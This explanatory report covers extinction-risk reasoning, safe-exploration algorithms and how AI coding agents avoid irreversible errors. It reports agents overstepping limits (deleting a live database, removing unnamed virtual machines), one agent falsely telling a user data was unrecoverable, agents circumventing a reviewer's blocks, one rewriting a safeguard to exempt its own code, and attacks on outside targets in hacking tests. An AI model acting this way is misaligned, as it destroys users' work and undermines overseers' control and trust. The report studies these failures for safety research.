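Physicists faced the same problem in March 1939, when Leo Szilard, Teller and Enrico Fermi discussed whether to publish their work on nuclear chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish, but accepted the majority's decision not to. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France published its own results anyway, and within weeks Germany had a secret nuclear project.

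### What survival proves

Anyone who studies past disasters lives in a world where none of them killed everyone, which can make a dangerous world look safe. This is an observation selection effect, meaning the evidence people can see depends on their being there to see it.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a simple model. A giant asteroid hits half of 1,000 planets with early life. Intelligent observers later evolve on one in ten of the planets that were hit and on all of the others. That makes 550 planets with observers, only 50 of which were hit. If the observers pooled their records, they would estimate the risk of an impact at 9 percent, although it was really 50 percent. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom later named this effect the "anthropic shadow".

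The effect is strong only for disasters that leave few observers. If nine in ten of the planets that were hit still produced observers, the estimate would be 47 percent, close to the truth. A nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, so if one had happened, somebody would most likely be here to know about it.

Critics agree that nobody can observe their own extinction, but argue that survival is still evidence. The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed a successful execution, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas also argues that the historical record is not biased in the way the shadow argument claims.

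For example, suppose people in 1945 thought a new weapon was equally likely to pose no threat to the species or to have a 50 percent chance of ending it by 2026. If they survived until 2026, they should lower the probability of the dangerous case from a half to a third, which still leaves a good deal of doubt. Someone who ignored their own survival would leave it at a half. The critics seem right about this case, because people could judge the odds beforehand and then see what happened. Prehistory is more difficult, because nobody was there beforehand to judge the odds, and philosophers disagree about whether our existence is itself evidence that the past was safe.

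Physicists once considered whether a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, could trigger a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Earth's survival is weak evidence that this never happens naturally, because no one would be here to observe the alternative. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom instead used the date Earth formed. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction reached them. Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so natural events of this kind probably happen less than once in a billion years. Cosmic rays already cause similar collisions in nature, which suggests that the collider is safe too.

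### The limit on natural extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of time humanity has survived to estimate an upper limit on its yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones. If extinction strikes at a constant rate μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would be 1 in 10, so the true risk is probably below that too.

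They also tested whether observation selection could undermine the result. If science begins with a lucky step that could happen at any time, the limits change by less than a factor of two. A species that faces a very high risk can produce scientists only if it does so quickly, and those scientists would look back on a short history. A long history like ours is therefore still evidence of a low risk.

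The argument fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because then every scientist would see a long history, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so human development does not seem to have followed a fixed timetable. The limits also fit the fossil record, in which early human species and their relatives lasted a median of about 620,000 years.

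But the limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. They do not cover nuclear weapons or engineered organisms, and they only partly cover natural diseases, because modern travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. By the same formula, a short record can rule out little.

| Years without extinction | Yearly risk that would leave a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that would leave a one in a million chance |
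|---|---|---|
| 1 (a new technology) | 9 in 10 | Over 99.99 percent |
| 81 (nuclear weapons, 1945 to 2026) | 1 in 36 | 1 in 6 |
| 200,000 (modern humans) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 2 million (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rely on rough guesses for dangers that people create. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, which is only an assumption, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes combined. Humanity's survival since 1945 can neither confirm nor refute such an estimate, because the chance of surviving until now would have been 97 percent even if the risk had been 1 in 3,000 every year.

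## What protects present AI agents from irreversible errors

The AI agents that companies now use for programming and office work are language models that run commands, edit files and send messages, often for hours with little supervision. Their protections against irreversible errors have rough counterparts in human life. They train in environments where engineers can undo every mistake, and they learn from text in which people describe their own mistakes. Further training gives them habits that take the place of instincts. These protections are weaker when an agent works with real data than they are during training.

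### Starting afresh after every failure

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. A program typically copies a software project into a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the world, and gives the model a task such as fixing a bug. A grader, often a set of automatic tests, scores the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the next attempt begins with a clean copy of the project.

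Training in a sandbox that can be reset is more forgiving than any childhood. A toddler can be permanently injured even in a padded playroom, whereas a model can destroy a thousand copies of a project and lose only reward. The model keeps what it learned after each reset because the training algorithm stores it in the model, not in the sandbox.

But the model learns only about harm that the grader detects. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for fixing a bug, and deleting a user's notes in the folder raises its chance of success from 80 to 85 percent. If the grader checks only the bug, training will favour deleting the notes. A penalty of more than 0.05 points for deleting them would reverse this, but somebody has to think to have the grader check for it.

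A reset also restores only what is inside the sandbox. In 2026, earlier OpenAI models misbehaved seriously in an incident that centered on very difficult hacking exercises and involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its new model, describes the stricter controls on training and testing that followed, including monitors that alert people who can stop a run. OpenAI also paused a large training run after setting the new requirements, and restarted it on 28 August.

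Sandboxes need to become stronger as models become more capable. Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, including the proxies that control a program's outgoing traffic. GPT-6 Astra succeeded against 10 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, succeeded against one.

### What a sandbox leaves exposed

Deployed agents often still run in a sandbox, but it now contains real files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that in the cloud, Codex, the company's coding agent, runs on an isolated machine with no network access by default. On a user's own computer, it can normally change only the files in the current project. These limits keep it from damaging the operating system or sending files to strangers.

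Users can loosen the limits. OpenAI at first gave Codex no network access in the cloud, but users wanted to choose for themselves, partly because an agent may need to download missing software to finish its work. Each such permission makes the agent more useful but also lets its mistakes affect more systems.

The sandbox also doesn't protect the project itself, which may be what the user cares about most. Programmers usually protect their projects with a version control system such as Git, which stores a snapshot each time someone "commits" their changes. If an agent deletes a committed file, the user can restore it with one command. Work done since the last commit has no snapshot, and a command that resets the folder will erase it. The same command can therefore be harmless just after a commit but irreversible once there is new work. OpenAI warns that requests as simple as "clean the folder"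 can lead an agent to run such commands.

### Two agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He reported on social media that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

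The backup made this error recoverable, but the agent's false statement nearly kept Lemkin from using it. Someone who believed the agent might have given up, or overwritten the old data while trying to rebuild it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a second case, from inside the company. A user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger one. When the agent could not find machines with those names where it looked, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of projects. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost. OpenAI mentions no backup, so any loss may have been permanent.

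Both losses stayed local. The cases help show how an agent can delete something it should not, but they don't show how often this happens, because people hear about the agent that destroys a database and seldom about the one that asks first. Both agents had the information that should have stopped them, since Lemkin had forbidden further changes and the OpenAI user had named the machines.

### Warnings that other people paid for

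In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. The collection includes manuals, accident reports and programmers' accounts of commands they regretted running, so a model can learn that a command erases a disk without running it. This is cultural transmission on a larger scale than any human apprentice could match, and it covers dangers that no single parent or village would know about.

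Evidence from 2026 suggests that agents often know about a danger and go ahead anyway. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. In one set of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol described its planned deletions and reversions more explicitly in its written reasoning than GPT-5.5 had. This made them easier for a monitor to detect and suggests that at least some were deliberate.

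Experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute show the same gap between knowledge and action. The institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to draw the model out of bounds, its reasoning always covered what the exercise allowed, but it still often attacked outside targets. It often asked the user for permission too, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Similarly, many of the new walkers hesitated at their mothers' warnings and then stepped over the edge.

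Human text can also pass on bad habits. Instructions for fixing a computer problem often include a drastic command that was safe for the writer but may be riskier for a reader who copies it. Developers can add better examples to the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that older Claude models behaved better after training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped. Such stories resemble a tradition, but developers can write them before an accident happens.

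### Teaching Codex to leave other people's work alone

Agents also need to be disposed to act on what they know. OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. Suppose an agent is rewriting a document when the user corrects a date in it. The agent finds a change it did not make and restores its own version, which erases the correction.

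OpenAI does not explain why this happened. One possible reason is that an agent trained alone never encounters anyone else's edits, so it may treat every unexpected change as a fault to repair. This habit would be harmless in training and become destructive only when the agent shared its files with a person.

To teach GPT-5.3-Codex not to revert users' edits, OpenAI had another model play the user during training and make conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned reward if it did not revert them. Training now included a danger it had previously lacked, but the agent could still make the mistake thousands of times without destroying anyone's work. OpenAI also added instructions to one version of Codex telling the agent to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

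OpenAI used this training method before GPT-5.3-Codex. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same method for GPT-5.2-Codex and reports a test of how well a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions, with a perfect score of 1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the GPT-5.6 card give later results.

| Model | Score published December 2025 | Score published April 2026 | Score published July 2026 |
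|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.83 |

The largest rise, from 0.76 to 0.88, came between two models that were both trained with a simulated user, so the simulated user alone cannot explain it unless OpenAI used it more heavily or more skilfully the second time. The first of the two, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored only 0.01 higher than the model before it.

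In April 2026 OpenAI reported results from a harder test, in which the agent had to undo its own changes after a long session and leave the user's alone. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.08 for preserving the user's work, below GPT-5.2-Codex's 0.18, although it had done much better on the original test. Both scores are so low that the models may have lost track of who had changed what. But the caution that GPT-5.3-Codex had learned in one situation clearly gave little protection in a closely related one. OpenAI then trained its agents on this situation too, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.57, still failing to protect the user's work in a large share of cases.

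GPT-5.6 Sol's drop to 0.83 could reflect the removal of instructions to be careful, a less careful model or both. Earlier models had these extra instructions in both the tests and actual use. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI removed them and tried to train the model to be cautious instead.

The July results also include a stricter measure, which requires the agent to complete the task correctly without overwriting anything. An agent that did nothing would score 1 for avoidance but 0 on this measure. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44. If the scores are shares of attempts, Sol left the user's data alone but failed the task in 39 percent of them.

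### A new test for GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported results from a different test of destructive actions. OpenAI has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next models in the series. The test puts agents into realistic workplace software for email, sales and project management. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task has a safe solution. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions telling the agent when to get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

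| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9 percent | 0.0 percent | 0.0 percent | 0.0 percent |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 percent | 7.4 percent | 6.8 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Leak of data | 14.1 percent | 8.8 percent | 4.3 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 percent | 8.4 percent | 1.7 percent | 1.4 percent |

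These figures do not continue the earlier series. GPT-5.6 Sol fell 0.17 short of a perfect score on the file-editing test but took destructive actions in only 2.9 percent of cases here, so the result depends heavily on the situation the testers choose. A rate of zero also does not mean that the behaviour never happens, because an agent that makes no errors in 500 attempts could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.6 percent.

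With the policy, Sol's rate of destructive actions also fell to zero. For this kind of error, a written rule about when to ask did as much as the improvements in the newer model. Such a rule works only for actions that its writers thought to include or that the agent can recognise as risky. Tools that sort actions by whether anyone can undo them could help.

Backups protect best against deletion, which was also among the rarer errors in this test and one that Astra no longer made. Leaks and unauthorised messages were more common, and restoring a backup does not undo them. A bank may be able to cancel a mistaken payment, depending on how soon someone notices.

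### Supervision by another model

Codex has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Like a parent standing beside a toddler, this can protect against dangers the agent does not recognize. Its benefit is smaller when both models make the same mistakes, which is common.

The agent must also accept the refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting agents just after Auto-review had blocked something. At its highest level of reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of attempts, mostly by repeating a similar command. GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a software warning, such as a message denying access, Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of attempts and Astra in 19 percent. The stakes were low in most of those cases.

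OpenAI also monitors agents' actions and written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. To estimate how often Astra would seriously misbehave, OpenAI replayed the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using simulated tools. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063 percent) and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour, which includes deleting cloud data without approval. In one case, Astra found that a safeguard blocked unreviewed code from going live, and it rewrote the safeguard to make an exception.

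At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI cautions that its coding work differs from what customers do, so this figure is only a rough indication of scale. A monitor also has to act before the harm is done, and a deletion can take less than a second. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. This matters more for subtle sabotage than for a crude deletion, which is usually visible from the action itself.

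### Would caution about files carry over?

Nobody can train an agent on every dangerous action in advance, so its caution has to generalize to new situations, much as Plaut and colleagues' algorithm applies a mentor's advice to similar cases.

OpenAI has some evidence that caution can spread in this way. It built the tests with Auto-review and with warnings after training Astra, so Astra could not have practised on them. In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a way to cheat by attacking a nearby system. Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training on other tasks, but had not built training exercises around this opportunity to cheat.

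Astra showed less restraint in AISI's hacking challenges, which offered a similar temptation, than it had in OpenAI's test. When the rules did not mention the internet, it took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts (12 percent), such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software projects. When the rules explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 attempts. All of this took place in a simulation, so nobody was harmed. The explicit prohibition prevented most of these actions, but nobody will yet have thought to prohibit an unprecedented danger.

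Anthropic's research helps explain when caution carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. Practising on the right examples may therefore help less than learning the reasons behind them. The researchers did not measure file deletions, so their results cannot show whether Claude or GPT is safer with files.

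Other work at Anthropic has been less encouraging. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in the *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Similarly, the infants who avoided a steep slope when crawling tried to walk down it. GPT-5.3-Codex's failure on the harder file test also fits this pattern. Kutasov and colleagues' success shows that lessons can carry over to new situations, but a developer cannot assume that any particular lesson will.

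It is also unusually easy to train an agent to be careful with files. A computer can compare a folder before and after the agent's work and detect every lost edit, so a grader can withhold reward exactly when it should. If an agent proposed to release a new organism or change how a continent's power grid operates, no grader could run the action to its end and score it. Developers could reward the agent for asking first in simulations of such cases, but they would then depend on it to recognise a real case that looked different from the simulations.

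None of these tests shows what an agent would do when faced with an unprecedented, irreversible action. An agent could score highly on a file-editing test because it pauses before anything it can't undo, or only because it preserves text that somebody else has typed. The first habit might well carry over to such an action, but the second probably would not.

### Do resets make agents careless?

An agent that has destroyed thousands of sandboxes without lasting consequences might treat real systems as disposable. This could happen in two ways. Training might reward haste because the grader overlooks the damage, as with the deleted notes. Or the agent might learn to be careful with real systems but mistake one for a sandbox.

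OpenAI raises the second possibility, that careless behaviour may come from a model mistakenly believing it is in a toy environment. AISI reports that in some earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, then went out of bounds. A model might write this because it believes it, or to justify something it was going to do anyway, so these incidents do not show whether a mistaken belief caused the behaviour.

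The same confusion makes good results harder to trust. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, the share was 9.6 percent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness of testing does not account for that improvement.

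Resetting an environment after every attempt does not by itself prevent a model from learning caution. Codex learned to preserve users' edits in environments that engineers reset this way. Pilots similarly crash in simulators without becoming reckless in the air, though they always know whether they are in a simulator.

To test whether resets themselves cause carelessness, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same penalties. One copy would get a clean environment after each attempt, while the other would have to keep working with the damage it had done. The researchers would then compare the two copies' behaviour in a setting that both treated as real. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did not make this comparison in the tests described here, so the effect of resets remains unproved.

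## Methods for safe exploration without a forgiving world

An agent that cannot count on recovering from its errors can ask someone who knows more, decline to act, work outward from actions it already knows to be safe, or keep to actions that it can undo or has rehearsed in a simulator. Researchers have proved guarantees for some of these methods and measured how well others work. But each method needs something, such as a knowledgeable mentor or a safe way to do nothing, that may not exist when an error could harm all of humanity.

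### Deciding when to ask

If a mentor chose every action, the agent would be as safe as the mentor but not much use. The agent therefore has to work out when it needs help.

Cohen and colleagues designed an idealised agent called Mentee, which can hand control to a mentor. Mentee starts with a prior over possible worlds and another over the ways its mentor might behave. At each step, it estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor took over for a while. The larger the expected change, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes whatever action seems best given its current beliefs.

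Mentee's chance of asking its mentor falls to zero over time, and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. It can stop asking because its priors leave only a finite amount to learn. Suppose Mentee already knows the mentor's habits and considers 1,024 worlds equally likely. Identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024. If Mentee asked only when it expected to gain at least a tenth of a bit, it would ask at most 100 times on average.

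Cohen, Catt and Hutter also tested an approximate version of Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave rewards, and others were traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7 percent of steps and collected more reward than the mentor or any of three agents that explored by themselves. So a mentor can be useful without being good at the task, as long as it knows what to avoid. But the mentor only makes Mentee's exploration safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may still generalise badly and enter a trap.

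In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent also checks, before each action it takes alone, that the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on its list. If not, it lets the advisor act. The list starts out finite, and each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The advisor never enters a trap, so any action it might take is safe. From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the likelier ones, and follows the best plan for it. The agent drops hypotheses that become very unlikely so that they don't keep it deferring to the advisor forever, but this creates a small risk of dropping the true one.

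If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, its total regret grows by a factor of at most about 1,000, so its average loss per step falls to a tenth. The number of requests grows about tenfold. But with 100 times as many hypotheses, the bound on regret is about 1,000 times weaker, and the agent would have to look roughly a trillion times further ahead to make up for that.

### Applying advice to similar cases

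An agent in the real world rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it cannot ask a mentor about each one. Plaut and colleagues therefore let their agent apply the mentor's advice to similar situations.

A prediction program predicts what the mentor would do. The agent then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If the two situations are close enough, the agent takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer and remembers it. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the prediction program keeps improving. Suppose the program predicts that the mentor would not order a biopsy for a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray. The agent skips the biopsy if the mentor once decided against one for a 3-millimetre spot, but asks if the nearest such case was a 1-millimetre spot.

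This relies on local generalization, the assumption that an action that is safe in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one. If each millimetre of difference adds at most 1 percentage point of risk, advice from a case 0.1 millimetres away adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. The agent does not need to know this rate, but its measure of distance must place cases with very different risks far apart. For example, if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, spots just below and just above that size must count as far apart.

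The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another:

- A program that makes few mistakes when it sees the right answer after every guess will still do fairly well if it sees only a random sample of the answers.
- If the agent also asks for help in unfamiliar situations, every remaining mistake uses advice from a similar case and therefore adds little risk.
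- An agent that adds almost no risk of catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor. The proof treats straying from the mentor's likely path as a kind of catastrophe, so an agent that avoids it keeps nearly the same opportunities.

Suppose a single number describes each situation and the agent acts 100 million times. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the agent asks about 1 million times, and its program guesses wrongly about 100 times. Each wrong guess adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 1 percent. The agent's regret is at most about 1 million, which is 1 percent of the available reward.

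The total risk matters because even a one-in-a-million risk per step makes a catastrophe practically certain within 100 million steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that the total can shrink towards zero, but only if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Without that condition, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost sure to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor could certainly have avoided one.

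### Why the guarantee weakens

Most situations take more than one number to describe. With n numbers, both the regret and the number of requests grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. The exponent is 3/4 for one number and 21/22 for ten. At an exponent of 1, the average regret per step would never shrink.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Exponent | Average loss per step after 100 million steps | Steps until the average loss is 1 percent |
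|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1 percent | 100 million |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.6 percent | 1 trillion |
| 5 | 11/12 | 22 percent | 10^24 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 43 percent | 10^44 |

These figures again leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The same percentages apply to how often the agent asks for help, so in ten dimensions it might still ask on 43 percent of steps after 100 million steps.

The bound weakens because the mentor's advice has to cover the whole range of possible situations. If one piece of advice covers a tenth of a line, it takes ten pieces to cover the line, 100 to cover a square, and 10 billion to cover a ten-dimensional cube.

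This limit applies to the worst case, and real situations may vary in only a few ways that matter. Starting with a collection of examples would also help. Even so, Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Among other things, it has to recognise every unfamiliar situation, and nobody yet knows how to make a program do that reliably.

### When the mentor has never seen the danger

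None of these agents is protected from a danger that its mentor does not know about. By Plaut and colleagues' measure, an agent that follows its mentor into a trap has zero regret. And nobody can confirm that Kosoy's advisor would avoid a kind of trap that has never appeared. If an agent had rightly asked the best chemists of 1930 whether to mass-produce CFCs, they would have told it to go ahead, and it would have damaged the ozone layer by following their advice.

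A mentor who acts can also be safer than one who only approves. Cohen and colleagues point out that some very dangerous plans are so complicated and unfamiliar that people may never carry them out, yet people may not recognise the danger when they see such a plan. If an agent hands over control, the mentor will choose something more ordinary. That protection is lost if the agent instead proposes its own plan and asks a person to approve it. Today's coding agents mostly ask for approval, so they lack this protection when their plans become too complicated for people to follow.

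A human mentor might also reply that nobody knows what would happen. The mathematical models leave this out because their mentors always choose an action. That reply is useful only if the agent can wait safely.

### When doing nothing is safe

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of 0. If it acts, it follows a policy that works well in familiar situations. By acting, it can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. Similar situations give similar rewards, so a very large loss is possible only in situations very different from the familiar ones.

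The agent draws a boundary around the familiar situations and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there does harm, then abstains in that cell from then on. The agent can therefore experiment quite freely, but only where the possible loss is limited. The boundary lies at a distance of ln T, the natural logarithm of the number of steps. For a million steps that is about 14, so if each unit of distance lowers the reward by at most 1, no single action lowers it by much more than 14.

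If the situations keep coming from the same source, the agent's average regret shrinks to zero. The main part of its total regret grows over time with an exponent of (n+1)/(n+2), where n is the number of dimensions. That exponent is 2/3 in one dimension and 11/12 in ten. The agent also gives up whatever it could have earned outside the boundary.

Liaw and Plaut proved that some caution of this kind is necessary. Suppose a situation is 2 units from familiar ground with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on, and the loss grows in proportion to the distance. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds the same amount to the expected loss, so acting even once without checking the distance has an infinite expected loss. But caution does not help the agent learn if every situation is far from familiar ground. The agent cannot find out whether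 acting would be worthwhile without risking disaster, so it must always abstain.

Every loss in this model is finite, so an agent that lasts long enough can make up for even the worst error, though recovering from a loss of 1 million takes at least a million good steps. The model therefore doesn't capture permanent losses such as death or extinction. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this and suggest studying inescapable traps instead.

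*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) studies a learner that classifies a stream of cases, some of them misleading ones inserted by an adversary. The learner can abstain on the misleading cases without penalty, but it does not know which they are. Ignoring constants and other factors, a balanced version of the paper's algorithm makes roughly 10,000 more errors over a million cases than the best available rule, and about as many needless abstentions. To reduce the extra errors to about 1,000, the learner may have to abstain on every case.

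Unlike Liaw and Plaut's agent, this learner has the advantage, in the main version, of seeing the right answer even after abstaining, like a forager who watches someone else taste the plant. But the algorithm counts all errors equally, so a limit of 10,000 errors does not make it safe if one of them could be fatal.

Abstaining makes sense for an AI doctor that can refer a patient to someone else, but it is a poor choice for a surgeon halfway through an operation or a program that balances a power grid. Suppose a new disease carries a 10 percent chance of disaster if nobody acts, and an untried remedy would reduce this to 5 percent. An agent that always abstains in unfamiliar situations leaves the risk twice as high as it would be with the remedy, and it cannot discover its mistake because it learns nothing about the remedy by abstaining. One agent's restraint also does not stop other agents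 from acting, just as one laboratory's restraint does not prevent another from building mirror bacteria.

### Working outward from safe ground

An agent that starts with some safe actions may be able to use them to find more. Kosoy has sketched a method for this, called the expanding safety envelope. Each hypothesis about the world comes with a list of actions that would be safe if it were true. The agent tries only actions that are on every list. As its observations rule out some of the hypotheses, more actions may be on all the remaining lists. The agent repeats this until it has found enough safe actions to do well, or until it can learn nothing more from the actions it has.

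Suppose a hiker does not know whether a bridge is sound. The path down to the riverbank is safe either way, and the hiker can see the bridge's beams from there. If the beams are intact, the hiker can cross and may find other safe paths on the far side. If planks hid the beams, the hiker would have to stay on the near side, even if the bridge were sound.

Checking whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard in general, but Kosoy argues that a computer can efficiently check whether this method will succeed for a given set of hypotheses. Kosoy leaves open how much reward the agent would lose while learning.

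SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause introduced in 2015, works outward in a similar way to adjust a machine or a treatment. It needs at least one safe setting to start from and assumes that similar settings give similar results. For example, suppose an engineer wants to run a machine faster without letting its safety score fall below 2, and each extra unit of speed lowers the score by at most 2. At speed 10 the score is 8, so every speed up to 13 is safe. At 13 the score turns out to be 6, so speeds up to 15 are safe too. At 15 the score is 3, and the limit moves only to 15.5, because the steps get shorter as the score nears 2.

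Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt avoids unsafe settings only with high probability. Users can choose a smaller chance of error, but the safe region then grows more slowly. The method also cannot cross a gap of unsafe settings. If speeds from 16 to 20 would wreck the machine, the engineer will never find out that 21 is ideal. Liaw and Plaut suggest that their agent could expand its region too, by moving the boundary outward around cells where acting has proved beneficial.

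People seem to search in a similar way. In 2018 Eric Schulz and colleagues reported experiments in which participants looked for high rewards while avoiding any below a threshold. Neighbouring options had similar rewards, and the participants' choices fitted a model that generalised from nearby options and followed a safe search rule. Participants also adapted to how risky the task was. This was a game, though, and people might behave differently if an error could kill them.

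Working outward is safe only if the learner measures something that gives warning before the danger arrives. Suppose plant breeders test new varieties outdoors. Each plant of the first variety leaves 0.8 offspring on average, and the next two varieties leave 0.9 and 0.95. All three trial patches die out, but the fourth variety leaves 1.05 and may spread across the continent. Breeders who recorded only whether each patch died out would have had no warning. If they had counted the plants, they would have seen the average total per plant sown rise from 5 to 10 to 20, and could have stopped before the fourth variety. When the kind of danger is unknown, nobody can be sure that what they are measuring would warn them in time.

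### Actions that an agent can undo

An agent can safely experiment more with actions that it can undo. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, examine what happens when users change their minds while an agent is working. If the agent has already done something irreversible that conflicts with the new request, no algorithm, however clever, can fully satisfy that request. Better tools might help, such as an email program that waits a few minutes before sending.

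One study tested agents on simulated tasks, such as planning an event, in which they learned the final request only after starting work. One method kept all the work before the first serious conflict and redid the rest, while another undid everything and started again. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about equally good (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, according to an AI judge), but starting again wasted 14.6 times as many actions. An agent that knew the final request from the beginning scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for learning it late.

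Such methods require knowing which actions are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 AI agent tools into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the tool changes nothing | 333 |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action makes acceptable amends at a limited, known cost | 18 |
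| Hard to recover | A person or outside process has to help, or the effort has no clear limit | 39 |
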